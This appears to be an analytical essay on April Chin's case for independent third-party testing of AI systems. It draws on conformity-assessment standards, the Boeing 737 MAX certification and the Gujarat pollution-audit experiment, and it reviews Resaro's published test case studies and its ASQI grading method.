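# April Chin's case for independent third-party testing of AI systems

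## Who is April Chin, and what counts as independent testing?

April Chin is co-chief executive of Resaro, a company that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a fee and has offices in Singapore and Munich. Chin argues that organisations should have evidence from independent testers of how well an AI system works before they rely on it, and that such evidence will help them adopt AI sooner. Chin's argument depends largely on what "independent" means.

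According to *April Chin*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Chin spent more than a decade in the Singapore Administrative Service, which supplies the country's senior policy officials, before taking up responsible AI in 2019 at BasisAI, a Singapore software company. There, Chin worked to get businesses to build governance into how they deploy AI. Chin has also led teams that turn written governance frameworks into procedures for business and technical staff.

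Resaro sells the testing that Chin recommends. Under the terms on its sales page, *PROVE IT. SHIP IT*, the client describes the system's intended use, provides access to the system and some initial test data, and picks a governance framework. Resaro's engineers then test the system on routine, unusual and hostile inputs, and write a report with findings and suggested fixes. Resaro offers the report as independent evidence for the client's board, customers and regulators. This commercial interest, though it does not refute Chin's argument, is a reason to distinguish Chin's own statements from Resaro's unsigned papers, and both from the work of people who have no testing to sell.

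### What Chin means by AI assurance

In *Demystifying AI Assurance*, an interview published in November 2025, the hosts of the technology podcast ragTech asked Chin, as a game, to explain AI assurance without using the words "safety", "alignment", "monitoring", "governance" or "risk". Chin described it as measuring, evaluating and communicating "whether your AI solution meets the expectations of your stakeholders".

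Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans. Measuring means asking the chatbot, say, five hundred such questions and counting the wrong answers. Evaluating means judging that count against a limit. Thirty mistakes may be tolerable if they concern branch opening hours but not if they concern repayment terms. Communicating means giving that judgement to the people who must act on it, in a form they understand. According to Resaro's company post *AI Assurance Explained*, many organisations treat this last step as a formality.

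Chin's three verbs also appear in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, academics and civil society groups. In both documents, the thing to measure is a system's "trustworthiness", while in Chin's version it is the expectations of stakeholders. Chin's version is easier to work with, since a bank can write down an expectation and check it, while two people may never agree on what makes a machine trustworthy. However, the verdict then depends on whose expectations are included.

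ragTech named three groups that Resaro serves: the operators who use a system, the engineers who build it, and the practitioners who see that others use it properly and within the rules. A loan customer whom the chatbot misinforms is in none of them. Partnership on AI wants well-founded trust to reach beyond buyers and deployers, to governments and affected communities. Resaro takes a similar line in Resaro's *A Field Guide to the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, where end-users and affected people are the ultimate beneficiaries of assurance. So the short list in the interview probably reflects who Resaro's customers are, and not a considered view that nobody else matters.

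### The quarrel over "interpretable"

Chin has found from experience that stating an expectation is harder than it sounds. On 26 May 2025, Resaro and Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, brought together 35 people from government, industry, universities and civil society for a forum on AI assurance. In a signed note to the participants, *Opening note by April Chin, Co-CEO of Resaro*, Chin (2025) recalled building a first AI testing framework with data scientists and engineers about five years earlier. The framework was meant to turn governance rules into something a team could carry out. Chin compared the experience to the song in which two people quarrel over how to pronounce "potato". One side asked for interpretable machine learning, the other replied that its machine learning was already interpretable, and neither could see what the other was missing.

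Chin did not spell out the two meanings, but *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a paper by Partnership on AI and Resaro that Resaro led, contains a close parallel. A technical team asked for "explainability" may produce a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. A governance team may instead want to be able to justify a decision to the person it affects. Similarly, some people use "fairness" to mean equal accuracy across groups, while others use it to mean that people with disabilities can use the system at all.

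These examples don't fit the song well. Chin's moral was that a potato is a potato however one pronounces it, and that both sides want innovative and trustworthy AI. They may agree on that general goal, but a saliency map and a justification are different things, and a system can supply one without the other. With a shared glossary, the bank's engineers and compliance officers would see that they disagree, but somebody would still have to decide which of the two the bank owes its customers.

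The quarrel also doesn't show that the tester must come from outside. A compliance officer and an engineer at the same bank could agree on what "interpretable" requires and test for it themselves. An outsider might help them understand each other, but so could any good project manager. Chin told ragTech that Resaro uses AI in its own tools to grade outputs and generate artificial test data, and that confidence ultimately comes from experienced people who care about the integrity of the process. A vendor's own staff can have that experience and integrity too. The case for independence also depends on the premise that the tester's relationship to the system affects how much a result is worth.

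### First, second and third parties

Chin did not explicitly distinguish between inside and outside testers in either the interview or the forum note. The usual distinction comes from an older field, the testing and certification of ordinary goods and services. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines that field's terms. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, though the result can be negative. A requirement is a stated need or expectation. This is close to Chin's definition of assurance, but it usefully adds that an expectation must be stated before anyone can test for it.

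Applied to the testing of AI systems, the standard yields three definitions:

- First-party testing is testing by the organisation that makes or supplies the system. Designers, owners, investors and promoters of the system belong here as well.
- Second-party testing is testing by an organisation with a user's interest in the system, such as its buyer. Consumer groups belong here, and so do regulators who enforce consumer protection law.
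- Third-party testing is testing by an organisation that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the system.

Even a public regulator that tests chatbots on behalf of consumers is a second party, because it takes the users' side. "Third-party" is therefore narrower than "anyone but the vendor". Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example of third-party testing from manufacturing, in which a laboratory that belongs to neither the toy maker nor the buyer tests a sample toy for heavy metals.

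Suppose the bank buys its loan chatbot from a vendor. Before the sale, the vendor's engineers ask the chatbot questions and fix the faults they find. This is first-party testing. The engineers know the system better than anyone and can fix faults quickly, but they may know little about the bank's loans, and their employer wants to make the sale.

The bank's staff then do second-party testing, trying the chatbot on the bank's own loan terms with questions that real customers have asked. The staff know the consequences of a wrong answer, but they may not know how to test a chatbot for hostile uses, and the manager who chose the vendor may not want to discover a mistake.

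Finally, in third-party testing, a laboratory that has no tie to the vendor and does not use the chatbot runs its own tests. The laboratory has less at stake in the results than the vendor or the bank. It also starts out knowing the least, because it must get access to the system from the vendor and an explanation of the loans from the bank.

All of these testers could ask the chatbot the same five hundred questions and count the same thirty mistakes. The labels describe who the testers are, not how well they test, and a vendor can test more carefully than a laboratory. This is one reason few people in the field want outside testing to replace the other kinds. Partnership on AI asks policymakers to recognise both internal and external assurance, and the UK government lists developers, deployers and third-party firms as organisations that can all carry it out.

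The same laboratory's testing can also be classed differently depending on who hires it and controls its work. If the bank does both, ISO/IEC class the result as second-party testing, because the laboratory is standing in for the buyer. If the vendor does both, the result is first-party testing. Resaro's *Our Story* describes the company as an "independent, third-party AI assurance provider", but under the standard Resaro has to meet that description on each job. A client that supplies a use case and some starting data probably does not control the work, but it probably would if it also picked the tests and edited the report.

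### Two harder cases

If the bank builds the chatbot itself, it is both supplier and user, and there is no separate, wary buyer to check the system. The bank may have a testing department that never speaks to the engineers who built the chatbot. That is good practice, but it is still first-party testing because the bank supplies the system. Testing by a hired consultant is also first-party if the bank controls the consultant. ISO/IEC use almost exactly this example.

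The bank would probably build its chatbot on another company's language model. Its tests of the model would then be second-party, because it uses the model, and its tests of the chatbot would be first-party, because it supplies the chatbot. A bank that reports "we tested our supplier's model independently" could therefore be telling the truth about the model even if nobody outside the bank has examined the chatbot its customers use.

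The other hard case is a laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays. Payment alone does not make the laboratory a first party. ISO/IEC warn against confusing the three labels with the parties to a contract, and an outside body becomes a first party when it acts for the supplier under the supplier's control. The work is therefore still third-party testing if the laboratory decides what to test and what to report. It is hard to see how the laboratory is independent if the vendor can choose the questions, rewrite the findings or have the tests run again until the score improves.

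The standard distinguishes independence from impartiality, which people tend to confuse here. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which includes freedom from conflicts of interest. A laboratory can be independent of the vendor in this sense and still have a reason to be lenient, because it hopes for the vendor's next order. Partnership on AI counts both paid firms and independent researchers as assurance providers, so a fee alone does not disqualify a tester there either.

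Some writers define third-party testing more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third-party assessment as one by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include the bank's separate testing department, which ISO/IEC would class as first-party. Resaro's field guide includes in its third-party zone advisory firms that help clients design their governance frameworks and also attest to how well the clients' internal controls work. A firm that did both for one client would be assessing something it had helped to design, and ISO/IEC class designers as first parties.

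Independently verifiable testing is easily mistaken for independent testing, but it is a weaker standard. ATxSG's *Assuring the Future*, which advertises a Singapore technology summit session with Chin among the speakers, says that credible testing must be "independently verifiable". The wording is the organisers', not Chin's. First-party testing could meet that condition if the vendor published its questions and scoring rules and gave outsiders enough access to repeat the test. Resaro helps developers do part of this with free software for testing their own systems, so Chin evidently does not think outsiders should do all the testing.

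### Testing as a way to adopt AI faster

Chin presents outside testing mainly as a way to make adoption faster and more confident, and only secondarily as a restraint. The theme of the 2025 forum was "Assurance for Rapid AI Adoption". A few months earlier, Resaro had joined the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a Singapore scheme that brings together testing firms and companies that make generative AI products. In Lianhe Zaobao's *Resaro joins Global AI Assurance Pilot by AI Verify Foundation in Singapore* (2025), a translated newspaper article, Chin said the aim was to "accelerate AI adoption" by giving organisations technical evidence on the performance, safety and security of their applications.

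The reasoning seems to be that doubt holds buyers back and evidence removes it. That fits a bank whose lawyers will not approve an untested chatbot. It fits less well with *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, in which Partnership on AI and Resaro describe organisations that adopt AI faster than they verify it because they fear falling behind competitors. If buyers are already moving too fast, honest testing should slow some of them down. Each account may be true of different buyers, and a test that clears good systems and stops bad ones would be worth having either way. But it is an open question whether testing speeds up adoption overall, and a company that needs customers has a commercial reason to prefer the claim that it does.

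Resaro mostly tests finished products in their intended use, which is called application-level testing, rather than the language models underneath them. The case studies in its *Sitemap* include a search assistant, an anti-money-laundering assistant, a triage tool for primary healthcare and a facial recognition system. For the bank, the test would cover the whole chatbot, including the model, the loan documents it draws on, the developer's instructions and the filters around it. A chatbot built on an excellent model can still quote last year's interest rate because someone forgot to replace a file, and testing the model alone would not reveal that error. Partnership on AI also considers assurance most critical at the system level. It wants governments to support AI safety institutes, the public bodies that examine the most advanced systems, in work that a test of one bank's chatbot would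 not cover.

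## Why should an outside tester be believed, and do other industries bear this out?

Suppose two vendors offer the bank a loan chatbot. One spent a year checking answers against real loan terms, and its chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong. The other skipped that work, and its chatbot gets 10% wrong. Both vendors give a smooth demonstration, promise accuracy and quote a high score on a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring systems under controlled conditions). If the bank can't tell which chatbot is more accurate, it has no reason to pay more for the better one, and the careful vendor gains nothing from its year of checking.

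Partnership on AI and Resaro base much of their case for independent testing on what economists call a lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. In their account, buyers cannot see how good an AI system is, and vendors gain by tuning their products to well-known benchmarks. Good systems are then "indistinguishable" from the rest, and a vendor that refuses to answer hard questions about its product loses no business. Chin told ragTech that a buyer cannot state an expectation and "hope in this black box that it performs".

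A vendor would make the same promise whether or not its chatbot was good, so outside evidence is more informative. A laboratory that gains nothing from a high score would report about 10 mistakes in 500 questions for the better chatbot and about 50 for the worse one, so its report depends on how good the product is.

However, the bank could ask the five hundred questions itself. Hidden quality is a reason to want evidence from someone other than the vendor, but a capable buyer can gather that evidence. The bank could also demand a contract under which the vendor pays for each wrong answer, which a vendor with a bad product would be reluctant to sign.

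A laboratory's main advantage over the buyer is cost, since it can test a product once and show the result to a hundred banks. But Partnership on AI and Resaro also hold that a good test must fit the particular use, and the more closely a test fits one bank's loans, the less useful its result is to the next bank. They acknowledge that tailored evaluations are expensive and hard to compare, and that smaller organisations often cannot afford them. So the argument for outside testing seems strongest for small buyers with no testing staff, but they are also the least able to pay a laboratory.

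### What insiders overlook

A developer's own testers may be honest and skilled and still miss things. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) made this case about general-purpose AI systems. Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, praised the companies' internal teams but doubted that they could cover every kind of flaw, from the effects of AI companions on children to help with cyberattacks. By Longpre's estimate, about a billion people were using these systems, in tens of languages, and the internal teams probably lacked fluent speakers of some of those languages. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and ordinary users would notice faults that an engineer would not.

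Longpre wanted outside testing to supplement internal testing, and proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, along with legal protection and payment for those who report them. Google had paid $12 million in the previous year to researchers who found problems in its software. People who found other kinds of AI flaws were mostly not paid, and often emailed just one company, posted on social media or kept quiet.

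This supports Chin only in part. Longpre asked for a large and varied crowd to examine systems after release, whereas Resaro sends a small team to examine one product, often before launch. One laboratory may have no more Tamil speakers or mortgage lawyers than the vendor. Resaro makes a modest version of the claim when describing a bias audit it did for a government agency, saying that a third party can check at a broader scale and scope than an internal team might.

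Finding a vendor's blind spots also doesn't require an independent tester. The vendor could hire a consultant whose report stays private, or employ a wider range of people. A buyer who can't see a product's quality needs a tester whose word they can trust, but that tester need not be someone who knows different things from the vendor.

### Cars

Resaro supports its case by pointing to older industries, though Chin did not make these comparisons in the ragTech interview. Sebastian Hallensleben, Resaro's chief trust officer, said in Sifted's *Quality is key* that nobody expects to be sold a car merely because its manufacturer calls it safe. Resaro's unsigned article *AI Assurance* uses accounting and cybersecurity as models, and the company's white paper *AI Assurance: Lessons from Safety-Critical Engineering* draws on aviation and nuclear power. AI developers have studied some of the same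 fields. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* introduces eight case studies on how other fields test and manage risk.

Crash ratings fit Resaro's argument best. In the United States, a federal agency buys new cars and pays laboratories to crash them. In Europe, the tests are run by Euro NCAP, a body that governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support. Carmakers pay for some of the European tests, but Euro NCAP controls the procedure and publishes the star ratings. Every car hits the same kind of barrier at the same speed, with instrumented dummies inside. A poor rating may reduce a car's sales but does not take it off the road. When crash ratings came to India in the 2010s, almost every model failed, and Indian cars have since become much safer. India also tightened its legal standards in those years, so the improvement isn't due to the ratings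 alone.

The comparison with car safety is imperfect. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) opens with the claim that consumers don't simply rely on carmakers' own safety assessments anywhere. But American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the legal minimum, and the government tests a sample afterwards. The independent part consists of the published ratings, the spot checks and the power to force a recall.

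Partnership on AI and Resaro admit that AI has no universal equivalent of a car's stopping distance. They say an error rate acceptable in meeting notes would be unacceptable in medical notes, and that controlled tests predict real use less reliably than braking tests on a track do. A vendor may also change its chatbot the week after the test. The two organizations call the lack of testing infrastructure "a solvable design problem", and Resaro's *Mapping the AI Assurance Ecosystem* says that standards and accreditation bodies already exist and could take on AI. By their own account, though, the car market needed decades of work and legal mandates as well as independent testers, and a market of voluntary tests would lack the mandates.

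### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is stricter than the rules for most AI applications, which need nobody's approval before release. An aircraft manufacturer runs and pays for most of the tests, but a public regulator decides whether the design meets its airworthiness rules. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft that fails cannot carry passengers, and the regulator can ground aircraft it has already approved.

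But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

Democratic congressional staff investigated for 18 months, and their report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The preliminary findings that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) announced earlier that year included "inherent conflicts of interest" among the Boeing employees who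 did certification work. The FAA sometimes overruled its own experts' objections, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

The government's own auditor, the Department of Transportation OIG, also found weaknesses in certification and delegation. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that these weaknesses led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA had the authority to refuse approval but did not understand the software, and the Boeing staff who knew the aircraft worked for a company with a schedule to keep. Taking all the work away from Boeing would have removed the conflict of interest, but it might have left the FAA knowing even less about the software. The laboratory that tests the bank's chatbot has the same difficulty, because being independent may mean it understands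 the system less well than the people who built it.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, an independent examiner applying the same rules might have approved the aircraft too. The inspector general also credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record, so delegation doesn't always end badly. The case is good evidence that official approval can hide a manufacturer's self-assessment, but weaker evidence that outsiders would have caught the fault.

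### Financial audit and the Gujarat experiment

Resaro's position is closest to that of a financial auditor. An accounting firm checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules, and the company pays the bill. If the auditor refuses to approve the accounts, lenders and shareholders may become alarmed. The auditor also faces risks. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) recounts how the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under an oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

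Unlike financial auditing, AI testing has no rules that everyone accepts and no overseer with comparable powers. But it shares auditing's problem that the examined party often picks and pays the examiner. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* justifies its choice of third-party work on the usual grounds that it prevents conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the third party depends on the examined party for its income.

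In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report. Yet plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

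The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
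- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, with 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors and 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

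Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked in both groups (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where the new terms applied, so the difference did not come from choosing more honest auditors. Suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit, so the reform did not end false reporting.

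The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. They had good reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An honest report on a chatbot might change much less if nobody acts on it.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the reform produced the result, because they introduced all the parts together, and they warn that the result may not hold in other sectors. They argue that each part depended on the others. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could still take bribes. If they were checked but not randomly assigned, they would still want a reputation for leniency. And if they were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, they would still invent readings.

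### What this means for a tester that clients pay

The Gujarat auditors were third parties in the ordinary sense, but that did not make their reports true. Resaro also works for paying clients. This doesn't show that Resaro skews its findings, but readers of its reports need to know more than that the tester was an outside company.

How far a tester can be believed depends a good deal on who pays. A bank that commissions a test before signing a contract wants an accurate report, because a lenient one would hurt it. If the vendor commissions the test to show to banks, the tester has the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. A bank's project team that has already spent its budget and needs a report to get board approval is somewhere in between.

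The usual reply is that a laboratory that approves bad systems will eventually lose its reputation, and Resaro could lose its accreditation as well. This works if the people who rely on the reports can find out that they were wrong and also influence who gets the next job. In Gujarat, the plants chose the auditors, so auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency. People inside the business worry about this risk too. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors.

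Chin's preferred answer appears to be openness. Besides its free testing software, Resaro has published its grading method, and Chin told ragTech that the aim was to "bring transparency into this whole testing and validation process". In an earlier Resaro announcement, Chin also linked open-source testing tools to public trust. A sceptic who also had access to the system could do something like Gujarat's repeat readings, but someone would still have to carry them out. Publishing the exact questions would also let vendors tune their products to them.

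Publishing test methods doesn't guarantee that the results will be published either. A vendor that fails a private test can withhold the report and try another laboratory. If nearly every vendor published its results, the bank could treat a missing result as a bad sign. Few do, so a missing result may only mean that the vendor never paid for a test. Crash ratings avoid this problem because the carmaker doesn't decide whether the public sees them.

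The Federation of American Scientists' proposal is the closest to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would collect fees from AI companies that opt in, accredit auditors and assign them to audits. This would stop a developer from shopping for a friendly auditor, although a company that disliked the arrangement could presumably stay out. Assignment could also leave the bank with a laboratory that knows nothing about loans. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

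On this evidence, a tester's credibility depends mostly on whether the tested party can choose a lenient tester, make payment depend on the verdict or hide a bad result, and on whether someone repeats a sample of the work. Being a separate company adds rather little. The tester must also understand the system, which the 737 MAX case suggests is a separate requirement. A bank that receives a laboratory report from a vendor can ask about each of these. If the vendor picked the laboratory, saw the results first and let nobody repeat the tests, the bank would probably learn more by asking the five hundred questions itself.

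## What does an independent test involve, and what have such tests found?

The bank could learn how often its chatbot gets loan terms wrong by asking it five hundred questions about them, but it would need other tests to learn whether the chatbot reveals one customer's details to another or can handle misspelled questions. Resaro uses a method called the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI) to decide what to test and how to report the results. Hallensleben's *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)* (2025) set out an early version, which Partnership on AI and Resaro have since revised.

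### How ASQI works

The tester and the deployer first write down what the system is for, who will use it and under what conditions. Medical vocabulary matters more in a hospital than in an accounts department, and speed under heavy load matters more to a whole company than to a team of five.

Next they choose about fifteen quality indicators, which are questions about performance, safety, security and convenience that a manager can follow. In ragTech's *From the Archives*, Chin explained that plain language is needed because the people who run a system, who want it to deliver results without breaking its guardrails, are "usually not technically trained". Hallensleben originally proposed about two dozen indicators because one number is too few and a hundred too many. The same reasoning now yields fifteen, so the exact number seems to be a matter of judgement.

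The tester then ties each indicator to technical tests that a computer can run and repeat, so each test must check something observable. Because "respect for data protection" can't be observed directly, for example, a program could search the chatbot's answers for a customer's phone number. The tasks and set-up should be close to those in real use.

Each indicator gets a grade from A (state of the art) to E (inadequate), and the deployer then decides which grade is good enough. A chatbot for a company's own staff probably needs less protection against hostile users than a public one. In one Resaro medical case, a healthcare provider wanted software to pick out abnormal chest X-rays for early review. Resaro compared the software with a practising radiologist, and much of the work went into choosing a setting that balanced false alarms against missed findings.

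Here is how part of a report on the bank's chatbot might look. All the numbers, grades and minimums are invented.

| Indicator | Test | Result | Grade | Bank's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state loan terms correctly? | 500 questions with known answers | 10 wrong | B | B |
| Does it cope with misspelled questions? | The same 500 questions, misspelled | 12 wrong | B | C |
| Does it keep customers' data private? | 200 attempts to extract data | 9 succeed | D | A |
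| Does it stay fast when busy? | 1,000 users at once | 1-second delay | A | C |

If A is worth five points and E one, the chatbot averages 3.75, or roughly a B, even though it gives away private data in 9 of 200 attempts. This is why Partnership on AI and Resaro refuse to combine the grades, comparing it to "adding up apples and oranges". With separate grades and minimums, the bank can see that the chatbot fails on privacy and that faster replies don't make up for it.

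Separate grades make the bank's choice harder when two chatbots meet every minimum but one is more accurate and the other more secure. The bank then has to decide how much each quality matters. With a single score, the tester would have made that decision for the bank.

ASQI also requires the indicators to be independent of one another, so that a strong result on one cannot hide a weak result on another. This is hard to achieve. In the table, most of the 12 wrong answers to misspelled questions were probably to the 10 questions that the chatbot also got wrong without misspellings, so the second row largely measures accuracy again. A better measure of robustness would count only the answers that changed from right to wrong.

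The boundaries between grades are also a matter of judgement. If the people who write the index decide that a B allows 5% wrong answers instead of 2%, a chatbot can move up a grade without improving. According to Resaro (2026), the European standards body ETSI is turning ASQI into a formal standard, TS 104 306. That would at least fix the boundaries in advance if the standard included them.

### An airline's search assistant

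Resaro has published accounts of several tests, though the earlier ones don't report ASQI grades. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a method most fully. It covers an assistant that Singapore Airlines had built to answer travel questions on its public website. The assistant searches the airline's own documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the reply. Two other systems that Resaro tested, a crime-statistics chatbot and a legal research assistant, also use this design, called retrieval-augmented generation.

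The airline had run several rounds of internal tests, using questions from its business units, and had fixed the problems it found. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, then worked with the airline and Resaro on an outside test. The three considered offensive output, bias, privacy and hostile prompts, but concluded that with the airline's safeguards in place, the main remaining risk was a wrong or incomplete answer. The airline's own risk assessment had reached the same conclusion.

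Resaro put together 2,800 questions. About a third were variations on the airline's internal test questions, with misspellings and synonyms, and a language model generated the rest. Resaro then split each of the assistant's answers into separate claims. "You need a visa and a passport valid for six months", for example, contains two. A language model compared these claims with a reference answer already known to be right. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that the assistant included. Further tests checked whether the search had found the right documents and whether the reply had kept to them.

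Resaro published no scores. Its account mentions a recall of 0.95, but only to illustrate what such a number would mean. Resaro also left the airline to set the pass mark, and named no fault that the internal tests had missed. The account is useful as a guide for other testers, which was its stated purpose, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how good the assistant is or what the outside test added.

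### The Singapore pilot and an anti-money-laundering assistant

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Resaro joined in 2025, was a larger exercise. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 applications with 16 testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They mostly made test data for each application and relied on people or language models to judge the results. The foundation considers model judges necessary because people can't read everything, but it wants people to check the models' judgments.

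IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) reported that risks depend on the industry, culture and organisation, and recommended involving subject experts throughout. The recommendation doesn't obviously favour outside testers, since the experts may be insiders. The people who know most about a bank's loans, for example, usually work at the bank.

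One of Resaro's two assignments in the pilot was to test FinMate, an assistant from Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software to financial institutions. FinMate summarizes suspicious-activity alerts and answers investigators' questions about them. A wrong name or amount could lead an investigator to the wrong decision, and a dishonest employee might use the assistant to look up customers' details.

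AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) gives the test in detail:

- Resaro had FinMate write 400 summaries. Half were in English, for alerts of different sizes, and 100 were in Mandarin. The other 100 came from records that Resaro had deliberately damaged with typing errors, negative ages and contradictory fields.
- It sent 300 queries to the chatbot. Some were ordinary questions, and others broke the rules, for example by asking for forbidden data.
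- It extracted the facts from FinMate's output and compared them with the known facts, again measuring precision and recall. For the forbidden queries, it checked whether FinMate refused.

The work took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's, plus about 290 Singapore dollars in direct costs, so nearly all the expense was skilled labour. Much of that labour went into inventing realistic cases, because Resaro had no real client data, and into writing programs to pick facts out of FinMate's irregular answers.

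Resaro's case study, *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, gives no scores, but says the company's testing helped to catch hallucinations (made-up statements) and to confirm that FinMate's controls were "airtight". A test of 300 queries can't establish that the controls were airtight. Even if every query had been an attempt at misuse and FinMate had refused them all, a true failure rate of 1% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The difference between 1% and zero would matter to a bank whose staff send thousands of queries a week.

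Resaro also found that the same language model could pass or fail a hallucination test depending on the instructions and setting around it, which is a good reason to test the whole product. Tookitaki's founder said the work had significantly improved the company's own testing practices, which suggests that companies can also learn from outside tests.

### Tests that changed a product or informed a decision

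A Singapore government agency hired Resaro to examine a tool that helps teachers write testimonials for students applying to universities and scholarships. The agency wanted to know whether the tool described students with similar achievements differently depending on their gender or race. Resaro generated many testimonials from varied student profiles and measured their emotional tone and formality. It also sorted the adjectives into seven categories linked to gender stereotypes, such as leadership, independence and concern for others. Resaro then used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to test whether gender or race affected any of these measures.

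Resaro's account of the bias audit gives no figures and doesn't state what the regression found. It does report that a small proportion of the testimonials contained made-up material and that the model misunderstood some of the local context. The agency hadn't asked about either problem, and the product's designers later dealt with both.

The interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg used to publish its yearly crime statistics as a PDF of several hundred pages. In 2026, a few weeks before a state election, it wanted a public chatbot to answer questions about them. A wrong figure could have become a political issue, and the ministry asked Resaro to test the chatbot first.

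This is the clearest published use of ASQI. Partnership on AI and Resaro describe twelve indicators covering factual accuracy, robustness, bias and offensive output, resistance to hostile prompts, and efficiency. A summary of the twelve grades formed the main part of a recommendation to the minister on whether to launch. Ministry staff could also look at individual questions to see where the chatbot failed and decide whether the failures mattered. The minister approved the launch. Euro Security's *Police crime statistics for 2025* (2026) independently reported that the state's new website had a chatbot to help users understand the figures.

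The grades are not public. Partnership on AI and Resaro say the chatbot has since performed as expected, but they give no error rate or number of complaints. The test evidently informed the minister's decision, but it is harder to tell whether it improved that decision, because nobody knows what the minister would have done without it.

### A faithful answer can still be a bad one

Resaro also tested a research assistant for lawyers, which finds court decisions and legislation and writes an answer from them. Resaro checked whether the assistant leaked confidential information and whether its answer stayed the same when a lawyer rephrased the question. It measured accuracy in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the assistant's answer that the retrieved sources support. Correctness is the share of claims in the reference answer that also appear in the assistant's answer, the same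 measure as recall in the airline test.

The assistant scored high on faithfulness, but its search often missed the most relevant sources. Partnership on AI and Resaro give no figures for either result.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a lawyer. Suppose the lawyer asks whether a tenant may end a lease early, and a full answer contains ten claims. The assistant finds one relevant statute but misses three court decisions. It replies with three of the ten claims, all from the statute. Faithfulness is 100% because the statute supports all three claims, so the lawyer will find no errors when checking the reply against it. But correctness is only 30%, because the reply leaves out seven claims. These include the notice period and a recent decision that takes away most tenants' right to end a lease early.

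An answer can also score higher on correctness than on faithfulness. If it contains all ten claims and five fabricated ones, its correctness is 100%, because this measure ignores additions, but its faithfulness is at most 10 out of 15, or 67%. A tester therefore needs both measures.

Even together, the correctness and faithfulness scores can miss what matters most, because every claim counts equally. An answer that left out only the recent court decision would score 90% for correctness and 100% for faithfulness, but the lawyer could still give a client the wrong advice. Resaro's account of the airline test lists weighting claims by importance as a future improvement.

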